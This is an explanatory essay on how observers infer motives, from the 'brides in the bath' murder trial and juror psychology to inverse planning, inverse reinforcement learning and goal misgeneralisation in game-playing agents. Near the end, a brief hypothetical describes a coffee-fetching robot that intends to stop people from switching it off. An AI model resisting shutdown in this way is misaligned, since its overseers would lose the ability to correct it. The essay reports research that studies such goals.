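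In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had both died suddenly. A medical expert had told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, a figure reached by squaring the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called this method "in general, statistically invalid", because it is correct only if cot deaths within a family are independent. The Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* explained that brothers may share genetic or environmental causes that make a second death much more likely.

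The mathematics magazine Plus made a rough estimate that allows for this. It took the chance of a first cot death as 1 in 1,303 and the chance of a second in the same family as 1 in 100, which gives about 1 in 130,000 for both. At that rate, around five families a year in England and Wales would lose a second child to cot death. A charity for bereaved parents reported hearing of one or two such cases a year, so the estimate may be too high. But the figure from the trial implied only about one case a century. Most of the difference comes from dropping the assumption that the deaths are independent, and the rest from using a higher rate for the first death.

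The court needed to compare two explanations for the deaths, as the odds in the Smith example do. Two cot deaths in one family are rare, but so are two murders of babies by their mother. The figure of 1 in 73 million covered only cot death, so even if it had been correct, it would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent. The Court of Appeal freed Clark in 2003, chiefly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results. According to The Independent's *Child abuse expert 'used statistics out of context' at cot death trial*, the expert had taken the figure from a study of infant deaths. The study's chief author later told a disciplinary hearing that the figure was "somewhat unreliable" because double cot deaths are so rare.

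An innocent cause is harder to find for the deaths of Smith's wives. The women were unrelated and died in baths in different towns. Smith kept telling doctors that his wives were ill, and each died soon afterwards. That weakens the argument that he simply married sickly women, even though Bessie wrote to her uncle about her fits and Alice wrote home about her headaches.

### Why the deaths point to money

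Even with accident ruled out, several motives could explain the drownings. A man who hated women, or who enjoyed killing them, could also have drowned three wives. Smith had other motives for violence at other times. He threatened to murder his first wife after she reported him to the police, and when he came out of prison in 1903 he went looking for her to take revenge.

Smith's lawyers argued on appeal that if the jury heard about the other wives at all, it should have heard only that they were found dead in their baths. The court disagreed, holding in a judgment partly reprinted in Harvard Wiki's *Rex v. Smith* that the jury was entitled to know the circumstances. Those circumstances matter even more for judging Smith's motive than for ruling out accident. We could infer little about what he wanted from the deaths alone. The wills and insurance show that he stood to gain, and the timing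 makes it hard to believe he didn't have that gain in mind. Margaret Lofty made her will on the day she died. Bessie Mundy died soon after a barrister advised the couple that she would always be free to make a new will, which gave Smith a reason not to wait.

Many husbands stand to inherit from their wives, and very few kill them. This is Davidson's difficulty again, since Bessie's will would have given an innocent husband the same reason to want her dead. Repetition helps because, if three wives die soon after their deaths become profitable, it is much more likely that the profit was connected to the deaths.

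The wives who survived provide the best evidence that Smith killed for money, but the trial dealt only with the three who died. In 1909 he married a Miss Faulkner, took £300 from her and deserted her. In September 1914 he married a servant, took her savings and all her belongings, and deserted her too. He had treated Bessie Mundy the same way in 1910, when he could get only her spare cash. He could take all this money while the women were alive, but he could get most of Bessie's legacy and the insurance on the other two drowned wives only if they died.

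Smith spared the wives he could rob easily, which suggests that he killed for money, since he didn't need to kill those wives to get it. If he had killed out of hatred or to be free of his wives, he would have had no reason to spare them. He also kept returning to another wife, Edith Pegler, between the marriages and after each of the deaths. He once gave her the servant's trousseau, telling her he had been dealing in second-hand clothes.

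Because Smith arranged Alice Burnham's insurance himself, the test does not settle why he insured and killed her when he had only robbed others. He may have learned from Bessie's death that murder made him more money than robbery. He may also have come to enjoy killing, and nothing in the record excludes a mixture of motives.

The American social psychologist Harold Kelley set out a well-known theory of such comparisons in *The Processes of Causal Attribution* (1973). He proposed that people explain behaviour by looking at what it varies with. If Zara criticises Ace, for example, they ask whether other people criticise him too (*consensus*), whether Zara criticises only him (*distinctiveness*), and whether she criticises him on other occasions (*consistency*). If everyone criticises Ace, and Zara regularly criticises him but nobody else, the explanation probably lies in Ace. If only Zara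 criticises him, and she regularly criticises everyone she meets, it probably lies in Zara. If she has never criticised him before, something about that day may explain it.

In Smith's case, consensus is low, because few other men's wives drown soon after making their wills. Consistency is harder to judge, because each killing involved a different woman. We have to treat the three wives as repetitions of one situation, and distinctiveness then depends on how we describe that situation. If it is "having a wife", Smith's conduct was inconsistent, since he killed three wives and left the others alive. If it is "having a wife whose death would bring him money", he killed in that situation and not in others. The second description fits much better and also suggests the motive.

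Kelley's questions help an observer decide whether the cause lies in the person, in whatever the person is responding to, or in the occasion, but they do not supply this description. Zara might criticise everyone because she is spiteful or because she thinks honesty does people good, and the observer would answer all three questions the same way in either case. To tell these motives apart, the observer still needs a discriminating test.

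### How jurors settle on a story

Jurors often hear witnesses in an order that has little to do with the order of events, and they have to work out what happened, usually without multiplying odds. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the *story model*, in which jurors construct a story and then choose the verdict that best matches it.

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain how jurors choose between stories. *Coverage* is the extent to which a story accounts for the evidence. *Coherence* is the extent to which it avoids contradicting itself or the evidence the juror accepts, fits what she knows about how the world works, and includes every important part. Good coverage and coherence make a story acceptable. *Uniqueness* makes the juror more confident in it, because a second coherent story would give her a reason to doubt the first.

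Motives help make a story coherent. Hastie and Pennington describe a story as a sequence of events "glued together" by motives and goals, and claim that it becomes less convincing if it leaves many of these connections to coincidence. Smith's defence was weak in this way because his lawyer could explain each drowning as an accident but could not connect it to the will, the insurance, the visit to the doctor and the search for lodgings with a bath. If Smith wanted the money, all of these fit into one plan.

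The prosecution's story was also incomplete, because nobody knew how Smith had drowned the women. The pathologist found no sign that he had knocked them out. A police inspector tested one method by pulling a policewoman under by the ankles, and nearly drowned her. The judge mimed another for the jury, which was to lift a woman into the bath and force her head down while holding up her knees, and he invited the jurors to climb into the empty baths and see for themselves. When the Lord Chief Justice dismissed the appeal, he said the judge would have done better to keep his speculations to himself. On the story model, those speculations might have mattered because they gave the jurors a way to complete a story they probably already believed.

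Jurors can also fit the same fact into opposing stories. O.J. Simpson, a former American football star, stood trial in 1995 for murdering his ex-wife and another man. He had been cheerful early on the evening of the killings. In the prosecution's story, he had been furious that day and had cheered up because he had decided to kill her. In the defence's story, he was cheerful because he had no thought of killing anyone. Both stories explained his mood, so the evidence about it did little to help jurors choose between them.

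The choice then depends partly on what jurors already believe. The defence also claimed that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington suggest that this was more plausible to African American jurors, who were more likely to have experienced or heard about police misconduct. They admit that this is speculation after the event, but it shows how two people with different prior beliefs can use the same standards and reach different verdicts.

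When the evidence does not include a motive, jurors may supply one. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a study in which twenty students thought aloud while deciding whether companies should pay punitive damages for deaths and injuries. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative. They usually connected its events by inferring the company's motives, and those who found against the company most often mentioned corporate greed. A company that decides against hiring more guards may well have wanted to save money, but it may also have misjudged the danger.

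In earlier studies, Pennington and Hastie had found that people who reached different verdicts had constructed different stories. People were also more likely to "recognise" a sentence as trial evidence if it belonged to the story that matched their verdict, even when they had never heard it. But they may have chosen the verdict first and made up the story afterwards to justify it, so these findings don't show that the story produces the verdict.

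To find out, Pennington and Hastie ran an experiment, which they reported in a conference paper, *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), a year before a journal published the full version. They had 130 college students listen to a recorded summary of a real murder trial, made up of 50 sentences for each side. The defence argued self-defence, and the students had to choose between murder and not guilty. Everyone heard the same evidence, with the prosecution's half first, and only the order of the sentences within each half varied. *Story order* followed the events as they had happened, while *witness order* followed the testimony as it was given at the original trial. Each side's evidence could come in either order, which made four conditions.

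| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% guilty | 78% guilty |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% guilty | 63% guilty |

When only the prosecution's evidence came in story order, 78 per cent of the students chose guilty, compared with 31 per cent when only the defence's did. The order alone made this difference. This is good evidence that being able to construct a story affects the verdict, because the experimenters set the order before the students chose a verdict.

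The results for confidence fit the model less well. Students were most confident when both sides' evidence came in story order, whichever verdict they chose. If uniqueness increases confidence, two good stories should have made them less sure. Pennington and Hastie acknowledged not predicting this, but took it as further evidence that the strength of the other side's story matters. Perhaps the students were confident simply because the whole case was easier to follow.

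The experiment also had the usual limits of a laboratory study. The students heard a single case on tape and did not discuss it with one another. Each of the four groups had only about thirty people, so small differences, such as the one between 59 and 63 per cent, mean little.

The larger differences support part of Velleman's worry that people believe stories for the wrong reasons. In this experiment, a story became more persuasive when it was easier to put together, but rearranging the sentences could not change whether the defendant had murdered the man or acted in self-defence. Putting events in order may also help jurors notice real causal connections that they would otherwise miss. When both sides had this help, the share of guilty verdicts was about the same as when neither did. The danger is greatest when one side has a clear story and the other has only disconnected testimony.

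Later results suggest that lawyers can create such an advantage. Hastie (1999) mentions an unpublished experiment in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* in which 75 per cent of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40 per cent after one that introduced the defence's. In another of his experiments, a weak defence story seemed to be worse than none, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

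Hastie and Pennington warn in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors give too little weight to whether a witness is credible and how well each step of an argument follows from the last, and they recommend that judges give more guidance on both. The prosecution's story in Smith's case was strong on these points too. Registrars, solicitors, ironmongers and landladies each confirmed a small part of it, and the defence did not dispute the facts. The jury could check this persuasive story against evidence that could have shown it to be false.

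### Motive, character and the doctrine of chances

American courts face the same question about other acts under Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule as amended in 2020, reproduced in *2020-2021 Updates to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, forbids using evidence of another crime, wrong or act to show that a person has a certain character and therefore acted in line with it. It permits the same evidence for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent, a plan or the absence of an accident.

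Character is relevant because past behaviour often predicts future behaviour, which is why employers ask for references. The ban exists because of two dangers that Bavli (2022) identifies in *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence*. If jurors learn that someone on trial for drug trafficking has been in trouble for it five times before, they may treat this as stronger evidence than it is. They may also convict him on weaker evidence, or punish him for his past.

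Evidence of motive need not involve any judgement about character. Suppose a man is on trial for killing an accountant, and the prosecution can show that he had been stealing from their firm and that the accountant had found out. The theft is another crime, but it also explains why he would want this particular person dead, so the prosecution does not have to argue that thieves tend to be murderers. He would have the same reason even if he had otherwise been honest all his life. Proving the motive does not by itself prove the crime, but it can help show who committed it and whether he meant to.

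Motive is harder to separate from character in a case like Smith's. Bessie Mundy's will alone was enough to show the jury that he had a reason to kill her. The deaths of Alice and Margaret were evidence that he had acted on that reason, but using them this way seems to involve assuming that he tended to do this sort of thing.

Edward Imwinkelried, an American scholar of evidence law, argues that jurors need not assume this. In a 1990 passage quoted by Harvard Wiki, he defends the *doctrine of chances*, under which jurors first ask whether so many accidents would be likely to happen to one person. His main example is *United States v. Woods*, in which a woman was on trial for killing a child who had suffocated. Over 25 years, children in her care had twenty episodes of turning blue from lack of oxygen. Imwinkelried asks readers to imagine that 2 per cent of American children have such an episode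 by accident, while 20 per cent of the children in her care had one. Without deciding what kind of person she was, jurors can conclude that either someone caused at least some of the episodes or she was extraordinarily unlucky.

Rothstein (2015), in *Comment*, objects that the doctrine does depend on reasoning from a person's tendencies. He thinks the jurors' instructions themselves require such reasoning, not just that jurors will disobey them.

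If the jurors are certain that the three drownings were not all accidents, it follows that Smith killed at least one of his wives. But he was on trial for killing Bessie, and he might have killed only Alice and Margaret. To conclude that he killed Bessie too, the jurors have to think that a man who drowned two wives for money is more likely to have drowned a third. The arithmetic in Smith's case relies on this assumption, because it compares a man who was drowning his wives with a man who was not. If killing one wife made Smith no more likely to kill another, the later deaths would not be evidence about Bessie's, and the odds would stay at 1 to 200.

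Imwinkelried can reply that the doctrine still reduces the dangers the ban is meant to prevent. Jurors comparing numbers of accidents do not have to decide whether the defendant is a bad person, so they may be less tempted to punish him for being one. He also thinks they are less likely to overestimate the evidence, because they can compare it with statistics or with their knowledge of everyday life. The Sally Clark case makes this second claim doubtful. Few people know from experience how often cot deaths recur in a family, and an expert gave the court a number that was badly wrong. The comparison in the *Woods* example would also be misleading if the children shared an inherited illness.

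Rothstein has a better reply, which accepts that the evidence is relevant but argues that the tendency it relies on is not necessarily the kind the ban is meant to exclude. Smith's jurors needed to believe only that he had a method of getting money from wives and was likely to use it again, not that he was cruel, greedy or wicked in general. That is a disposition, but a much narrower one than a character trait such as greed, and the evidence for it is in the details the three deaths shared. Jurors would have learned more about his general character from his earlier convictions for theft, but much less about how Bessie died.

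Bavli would rather call this character evidence and make an open exception for it. He argues that judges now admit it by pretending it has nothing to do with character, and that later courts cite those decisions to admit ordinary evidence of bad character. Under his exception, a judge would weigh how much the evidence helps against the unfair prejudice it could cause. An open exception seems more honest than denying that jurors are reasoning from a tendency. It would also give the judge a reason to ask, before the jury heard about the other events, whether they could all have had the same innocent cause.

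## How observers infer a goal from the path an agent takes

People often decide what a stranger wants after watching him for a few seconds. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used short animations of a hungry student on a university campus to study how people do this.

A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks visit the campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck.

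People who watch this think that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears. They could not reach this conclusion by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards. They have to consider what he believed as well as where he went.

The researchers made 78 animations by varying the layout of the campus, the trucks present, the student's starting point and his path. Sixteen volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot when he set out. The researchers compared these ratings with a computer model's output. In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, changes his beliefs to match, and takes an efficient route to food he likes. Each step requires a little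 effort.

They also tried three simpler models. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | What he wants | What he believes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
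| No beliefs or desires, only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Two of these models failed on beliefs because of their assumptions. One assumes the student already knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, so it cannot explain why he went to look. The other assumes that walking takes no effort, in which case a detour is no evidence that he hoped to find anything.

The model based on movement alone matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did. But it needed five separately fitted weights, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters, whereas people's ratings were more finely graded. It also did worse in a second experiment, in which 176 Americans had to work out where three food carts were by watching a walker who could see them. This time the participants knew which food the walker preferred. The full model's predictions correlated with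 their answers at 0.91, and the movement model's at 0.61.

These figures are impressive for such a simple account of the mind, but the 0.91 for desires should be interpreted with care. People's ratings of what the student wanted depended mostly on which of seven broad kinds of path he took. Among paths of the same kind, differences in the model's predictions did not match differences in people's ratings. Baker and colleagues also left five animations out of the analysis because no rational student would have behaved that way, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people explain behaviour that makes no sense to them.

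### Working backwards from actions to goals

When someone plans, she starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can reverse this by asking which goal would have led to the actions she saw. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as a model of how people understand actions. The basic rule is:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

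The last term is the observer's prior for that goal, which she multiplies by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after doing this for every goal, she divides each product by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

She also needs some way to estimate how someone with a given goal would act. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the action that is best for their goal but sometimes choose a worse one, and that the worse it is, the less often they choose it:

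P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if it is very large, the agent almost always chooses the best action. In the first food-truck experiment, the model matched people's ratings best with β at 2.5.

Suppose the student wants either Korean or Mexican food, and can either go straight to the Korean truck or look behind the building. If he wants Korean food, the detour wastes effort. Suppose it is worth 0.88 less to him than going straight there. The formula then gives a probability of 0.1 that he takes it. If he wants Mexican food, he might find it behind the building. Suppose this chance makes the detour worth 0.34 more to him than going straight to the Korean truck. The probability that he takes it is then 0.7.

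When he takes the detour, an observer who had thought the two goals equally likely calculates 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Korean and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for Mexican. The total is 0.40, so the probability that he wants Mexican food is 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or 0.875.

Another observer has seen him eat Korean food on nine days out of ten, so she starts with a prior of 0.9 for Korean. She calculates 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for Korean and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for Mexican, which makes the probability that he wants Mexican food 0.07 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.44. Both observers saw the same detour and agreed about how well it fitted each goal, but their different priors led them to different guesses about which food he wanted.

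The full model does this for combinations of desires and beliefs. A student who loves Mexican food but knows that the Mexican truck has not come today would go straight to the Korean truck, just like a student who prefers Korean food. The observer therefore has to estimate how likely each path would be under each combination of desire and belief. The model also updates its estimates as the student walks. In the original animation, the evidence that he wants Mexican food is stronger once he turns away from the Lebanese truck, because we then know he was not looking for Lebanese food.

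The student may have gone behind the building because he wanted Mexican food, or because he wanted to know what was there. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully separate these explanations. It treats looking as a step towards eating, which is probably right for a hungry student but would be wrong for someone who wanted to photograph food trucks.

### When the prior does most of the work

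Inverse planning works well in this example because the detour is seven times as likely under one goal as under the other. Many actions are much less informative. If Zara was equally likely to tell Ace that he had been cruel whether she wanted to help him or hurt him, her telling him doesn't change the observer's belief about her motive.

People often overestimate how self-interested others are, as they do with paid blood donors. Suppose a clinic pays its donors, and 30 per cent of them come mainly for the money, but an observer believes that 70 per cent do. Both kinds of donor turn up, so she can't correct her estimate by watching them. She might discover her mistake if the clinic stopped paying, but its managers will not risk that if they share her view of donors. A mistaken prior can therefore last for years without anyone reasoning badly.

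People also tend to assume worse motives in groups they oppose. In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014), Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges studied Israelis and Palestinians, and Republicans and Democrats in the United States. Members of each group tended to think that their own side acted more out of love for its own people than hatred of its opponents, and that the other side acted more out of hatred than love. These beliefs contradict each other, so at most one side in each conflict could be right, and quite possibly neither was.

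Some invented figures show how such a prior can persist despite evidence against it. Suppose a group motivated by love for its own people is three times as likely to make a concession as one motivated by hatred. When a group makes a concession, an opponent who was 80 per cent sure that its motive was hatred should now be about 57 per cent sure, and a supporter who was 20 per cent sure should now be about 8 per cent sure. Both have updated correctly, but the opponent still thinks hatred is more likely than not.

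The opponent may not move even this far. If she thinks a hateful group would make concessions as a trick, she will regard the concession as equally likely under both motives and learn nothing from it. Her low opinion of the group then affects how she reads the evidence as well as her starting point. Waytz and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats judged each other's motives less harshly when they could earn money for accuracy, which suggests that people can do better when they have a reason to try.

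### Comparing what someone chose with what she rejected

In *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965), the social psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis advised observers to learn more from a single action by comparing the option a person chose with those she rejected. Consequences that all the options share cannot explain her choice. The explanation has to lie in the consequences that differ, which Jones and Davis called *non-common effects*.

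Suppose Zara could have spoken to Ace in private or at dinner in front of their friends. Either way, he would have learned that he had been cruel, but only the dinner would have humiliated him. If she waited for the dinner, we have some reason to think she wanted to humiliate him. If she took him aside instead, it is more likely that she meant to be kind.

Non-common effects matter for the same reason in the formula for noisy choice. A benefit that both options share adds the same amount to the value of each, so it doesn't change the probability of choosing one over the other. An observer also learns most when the options differ in only a few ways. If the dinner was also Zara's last chance to speak before Ace went abroad, she may have chosen it for that reason.

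Jones and Davis added that a choice reveals little about a person if almost anyone would have made it. If Zara takes the better paid of two otherwise similar jobs, we learn only that she is like other people, but if she takes the worse paid one, we learn that something about it mattered more to her than money. Jones and Davis called inferring a matching disposition from an action a *correspondent inference*, and thought it was safest when the choice was unusual and had few effects that the alternatives lacked.

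To use the rule, an observer has to know what the person thought her options were. If it never occurred to Zara to speak at dinner, her silence is no evidence of kindness. The food-truck experiments avoided this difficulty because participants could see which places the student had not yet been able to look at. When he went straight to the Korean truck, they could tell he was content with Korean food, but they had little basis for deciding which of the other two he preferred.

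### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in a more general form. In *reinforcement learning*, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to act so as to get more of them. The *reward function* defines how much reward each situation or action brings. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It resembles inverse planning, with a reward function in place of a goal.

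Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the agent acts perfectly. One of them gives zero reward for everything. If nothing matters to the student, walking round the building is as rational as anything else he could do. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero function and, like Jones and Davis's rule, compares what the agent did with what it could have done. It is a sensible way to choose between reward functions, but it doesn't prove that the chosen one is correct.

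*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examined how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by choosing the environments in which she watches. If we doubled the value a student places on every lunch, he would still prefer the same ones, so even his perfect choices cannot reveal the scale of his values. This ambiguity is harmless because his order of preference stays the same. A more serious ambiguity arises when two different goals lead to the same actions in the environment being observed. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can rearrange the environment freely can remove this second ambiguity with only a small number of experiments.

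*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that watching an agent in two suitably different environments is typically enough to identify its goal, provided that its choices are noisy in a known way. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the observer can also watch several agents who share a goal in different surroundings, or one agent whose surroundings change. These results support what the surviving wives suggested in Smith's case, that changing the conditions can reveal more about a motive than repeating them.

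### Wanting one thing or being bad at getting another

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an ambiguity that remains even when an observer sees the agent in more environments. An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how it turns those wants into actions, a process they call the agent's *planner*. The observer sees only the behaviour, so she can explain it by different wants if she also assumes a different planner.

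For the student, the possibilities include these:

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Mexican food most of all | Sensibly |
| Mexican food least of all | Exactly backwards, so that he does whatever serves his wants worst |
| Nothing | His wants have no effect on what he does |
| To take exactly the steps that he takes | He does whatever is most rewarding at each step |

Most of these explanations are absurd, but each fits every step the student took, and each would still fit however many campuses we sent him to. For example, if he walks eagerly to the Mexican truck the next time it comes, a man who hated Mexican food and planned backwards would do the same.

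Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. The backwards planner is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign in front of both the wants and the plan. The student who wants nothing and the one who wants exactly the steps he takes also have short descriptions. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, and these two contain very little else.

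Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than its absurd alternatives, because it has to include a great deal about human error. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a plausible conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen explanation was very short.

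All four explanations give the same prediction about where the student will walk tomorrow, so someone who only wants to predict his route doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters to a friend who offers to fetch his lunch, because if she assumes that he plans sensibly when he really plans backwards, she will bring him the food he hates.

In practice nobody makes this mistake. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and argue that nobody could learn these from observation alone. Baker and colleagues built such assumptions into their model when they made the student efficient and kept his tastes the same throughout his walk. Dennett's intentional stance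 also excludes the backwards planner from the start, since it treats the agent as rational. With assumptions like these, an observer can again learn what an agent wants by watching him in new environments. For example, if the student is roughly sensible and walks to the Mexican truck whenever it comes, the observer can conclude that he likes Mexican food.

The assumptions can still be wrong. The formula for noisy choice treats mistakes as random, so they should even out over time, but people often repeat the same mistake. A man who sincerely wants to give up smoking may still buy cigarettes every evening. An observer who uses the formula will conclude that he prefers smoking to giving up, and will become more confident with each purchase. Asking him would help, but his answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of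 their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people may make a similar error. The assumption that others act efficiently is probably quite accurate for someone walking to lunch, but people may also apply it where it is much less accurate, such as to decisions about money and risk. They would then see a purpose in a blunder, which would be a particular danger when explaining an opponent's mistake.

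### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers can change a computer program's environment as they like and watch what it does. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent, here a program that plays the game. The agent started each level at the left and was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

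The trained agent was good at reaching the coin. An observer could have watched thousands of successful runs without knowing whether it was heading for the coin or the right-hand end of the level, because both goals led to the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued something other than what the researchers had rewarded. They had specified the reward correctly, giving it only for reaching the coin. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the reward did not favour going to the coin over going to the right. Which goal the agent learned depended on which was easier to learn.

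Moving the coin did not show whether the agent was trying to reach the end wall or simply to move right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. On all 114 occasions when it reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept moving right.

This agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the actor and the critic seemed to have learned different goals. To say what "the agent" was after, we have to specify which part we mean or decide that only its movements count. Langosco and colleagues judge by the movements, as an observer of the food-truck student would have to do.

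In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases they counted. Nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape, so an observer would have had to run this test to learn which one it followed. In a third game, the agent received rewards for opening chests, but keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half. It had come to treat keys almost as an end in themselves, much as a person who starts saving for a house may come to value the money for its own sake.

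Langosco and colleagues propose a way to check whether such an agent has a goal at all, which they tried in a small grid world. They compared how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed set of moves with no goal. A path that led reliably to the wrong square was almost certainly goal-directed by this measure. The path of an agent that got stuck when they moved its starting point had only about a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The method is inverse planning with "no goal" added to the list of explanations. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

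Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also trained an agent with the coin scattered over the last fifth of the level, and it went on to find coins anywhere. Both changes moved the coin away from the end of some levels, so an agent that only moved right would sometimes miss its reward.

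*CoinRun* (2023) shows that a success rate can mislead an observer about an agent's goal. A standard agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still collected it in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent gets the coin more than half the time without aiming for it, seeing it collect one coin is weak evidence that it wanted to. Even if an agent aiming for the coin always got it, one success would multiply the odds in favour of that goal by only about 1.8. An observer learns more from seeing the agent run past a coin it could easily have reached.

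The same paper reports a method called ACE for avoiding the problem. The ACE agent also trained with the coin at the end of the level, but it then continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved. It learned to go for the coin there without any reward information from those levels. The original behaviour therefore depended on the agent and its training method, not only on the coin's fixed position in training, and an observer who had seen one agent run past a coin should not assume that the next would do the same.

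### Whether the act would lose its point

MacIntyre asked whether the gardener would keep digging if he learned that it no longer pleased his wife. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar question into a formal definition of intention, with the result guaranteed instead of taken away. Under this definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by acting in a certain way if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

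Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it. His lack of intent doesn't excuse him for destroying it.

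The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. If a robot has to operate an espresso machine to fetch someone a coffee, it intends to operate the machine. If fetching the coffee also requires stopping people from switching the robot off, it intends to do that too. Researchers have since examined this possibility in AI models.

People often have more than one reason for acting, so the definition covers sets of outcomes as well as single ones. Suppose the gardener values pleasing his wife at 5, the benefit to his health at 4, and the effort of digging at −3. Digging is then worth 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. If sitting in his armchair would please his wife just as much, it would be worth only 5, and he would still dig. If it would give him only the health benefit, it would be worth 4. The armchair is at least as good as digging only if it provides both benefits, so he intends both. The intended set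 is the smallest one that makes the alternative at least as good, which excludes irrelevant effects such as disturbing the worms.

These sums depend on what the gardener values, not on which of his reasons moved him to dig. If he valued his health but was thinking only of his wife, the sums would be the same, and by the definition he would be digging for his health too. The definition therefore does not meet Davidson's challenge of distinguishing a reason someone acts on from one he merely has. It is better at separating a person's goals from the side effects of his actions.

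The definition depends on what the agent believes, which an observer usually cannot see, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour. The observer arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice in every altered environment and keeps to its original behaviour only when that is strictly better than the alternative. No real agent chooses that well, so in practice a change in behaviour is only evidence of intention, and it is stronger evidence the more rational the agent is.

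They apply this version to the CoinRun agents. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, it carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

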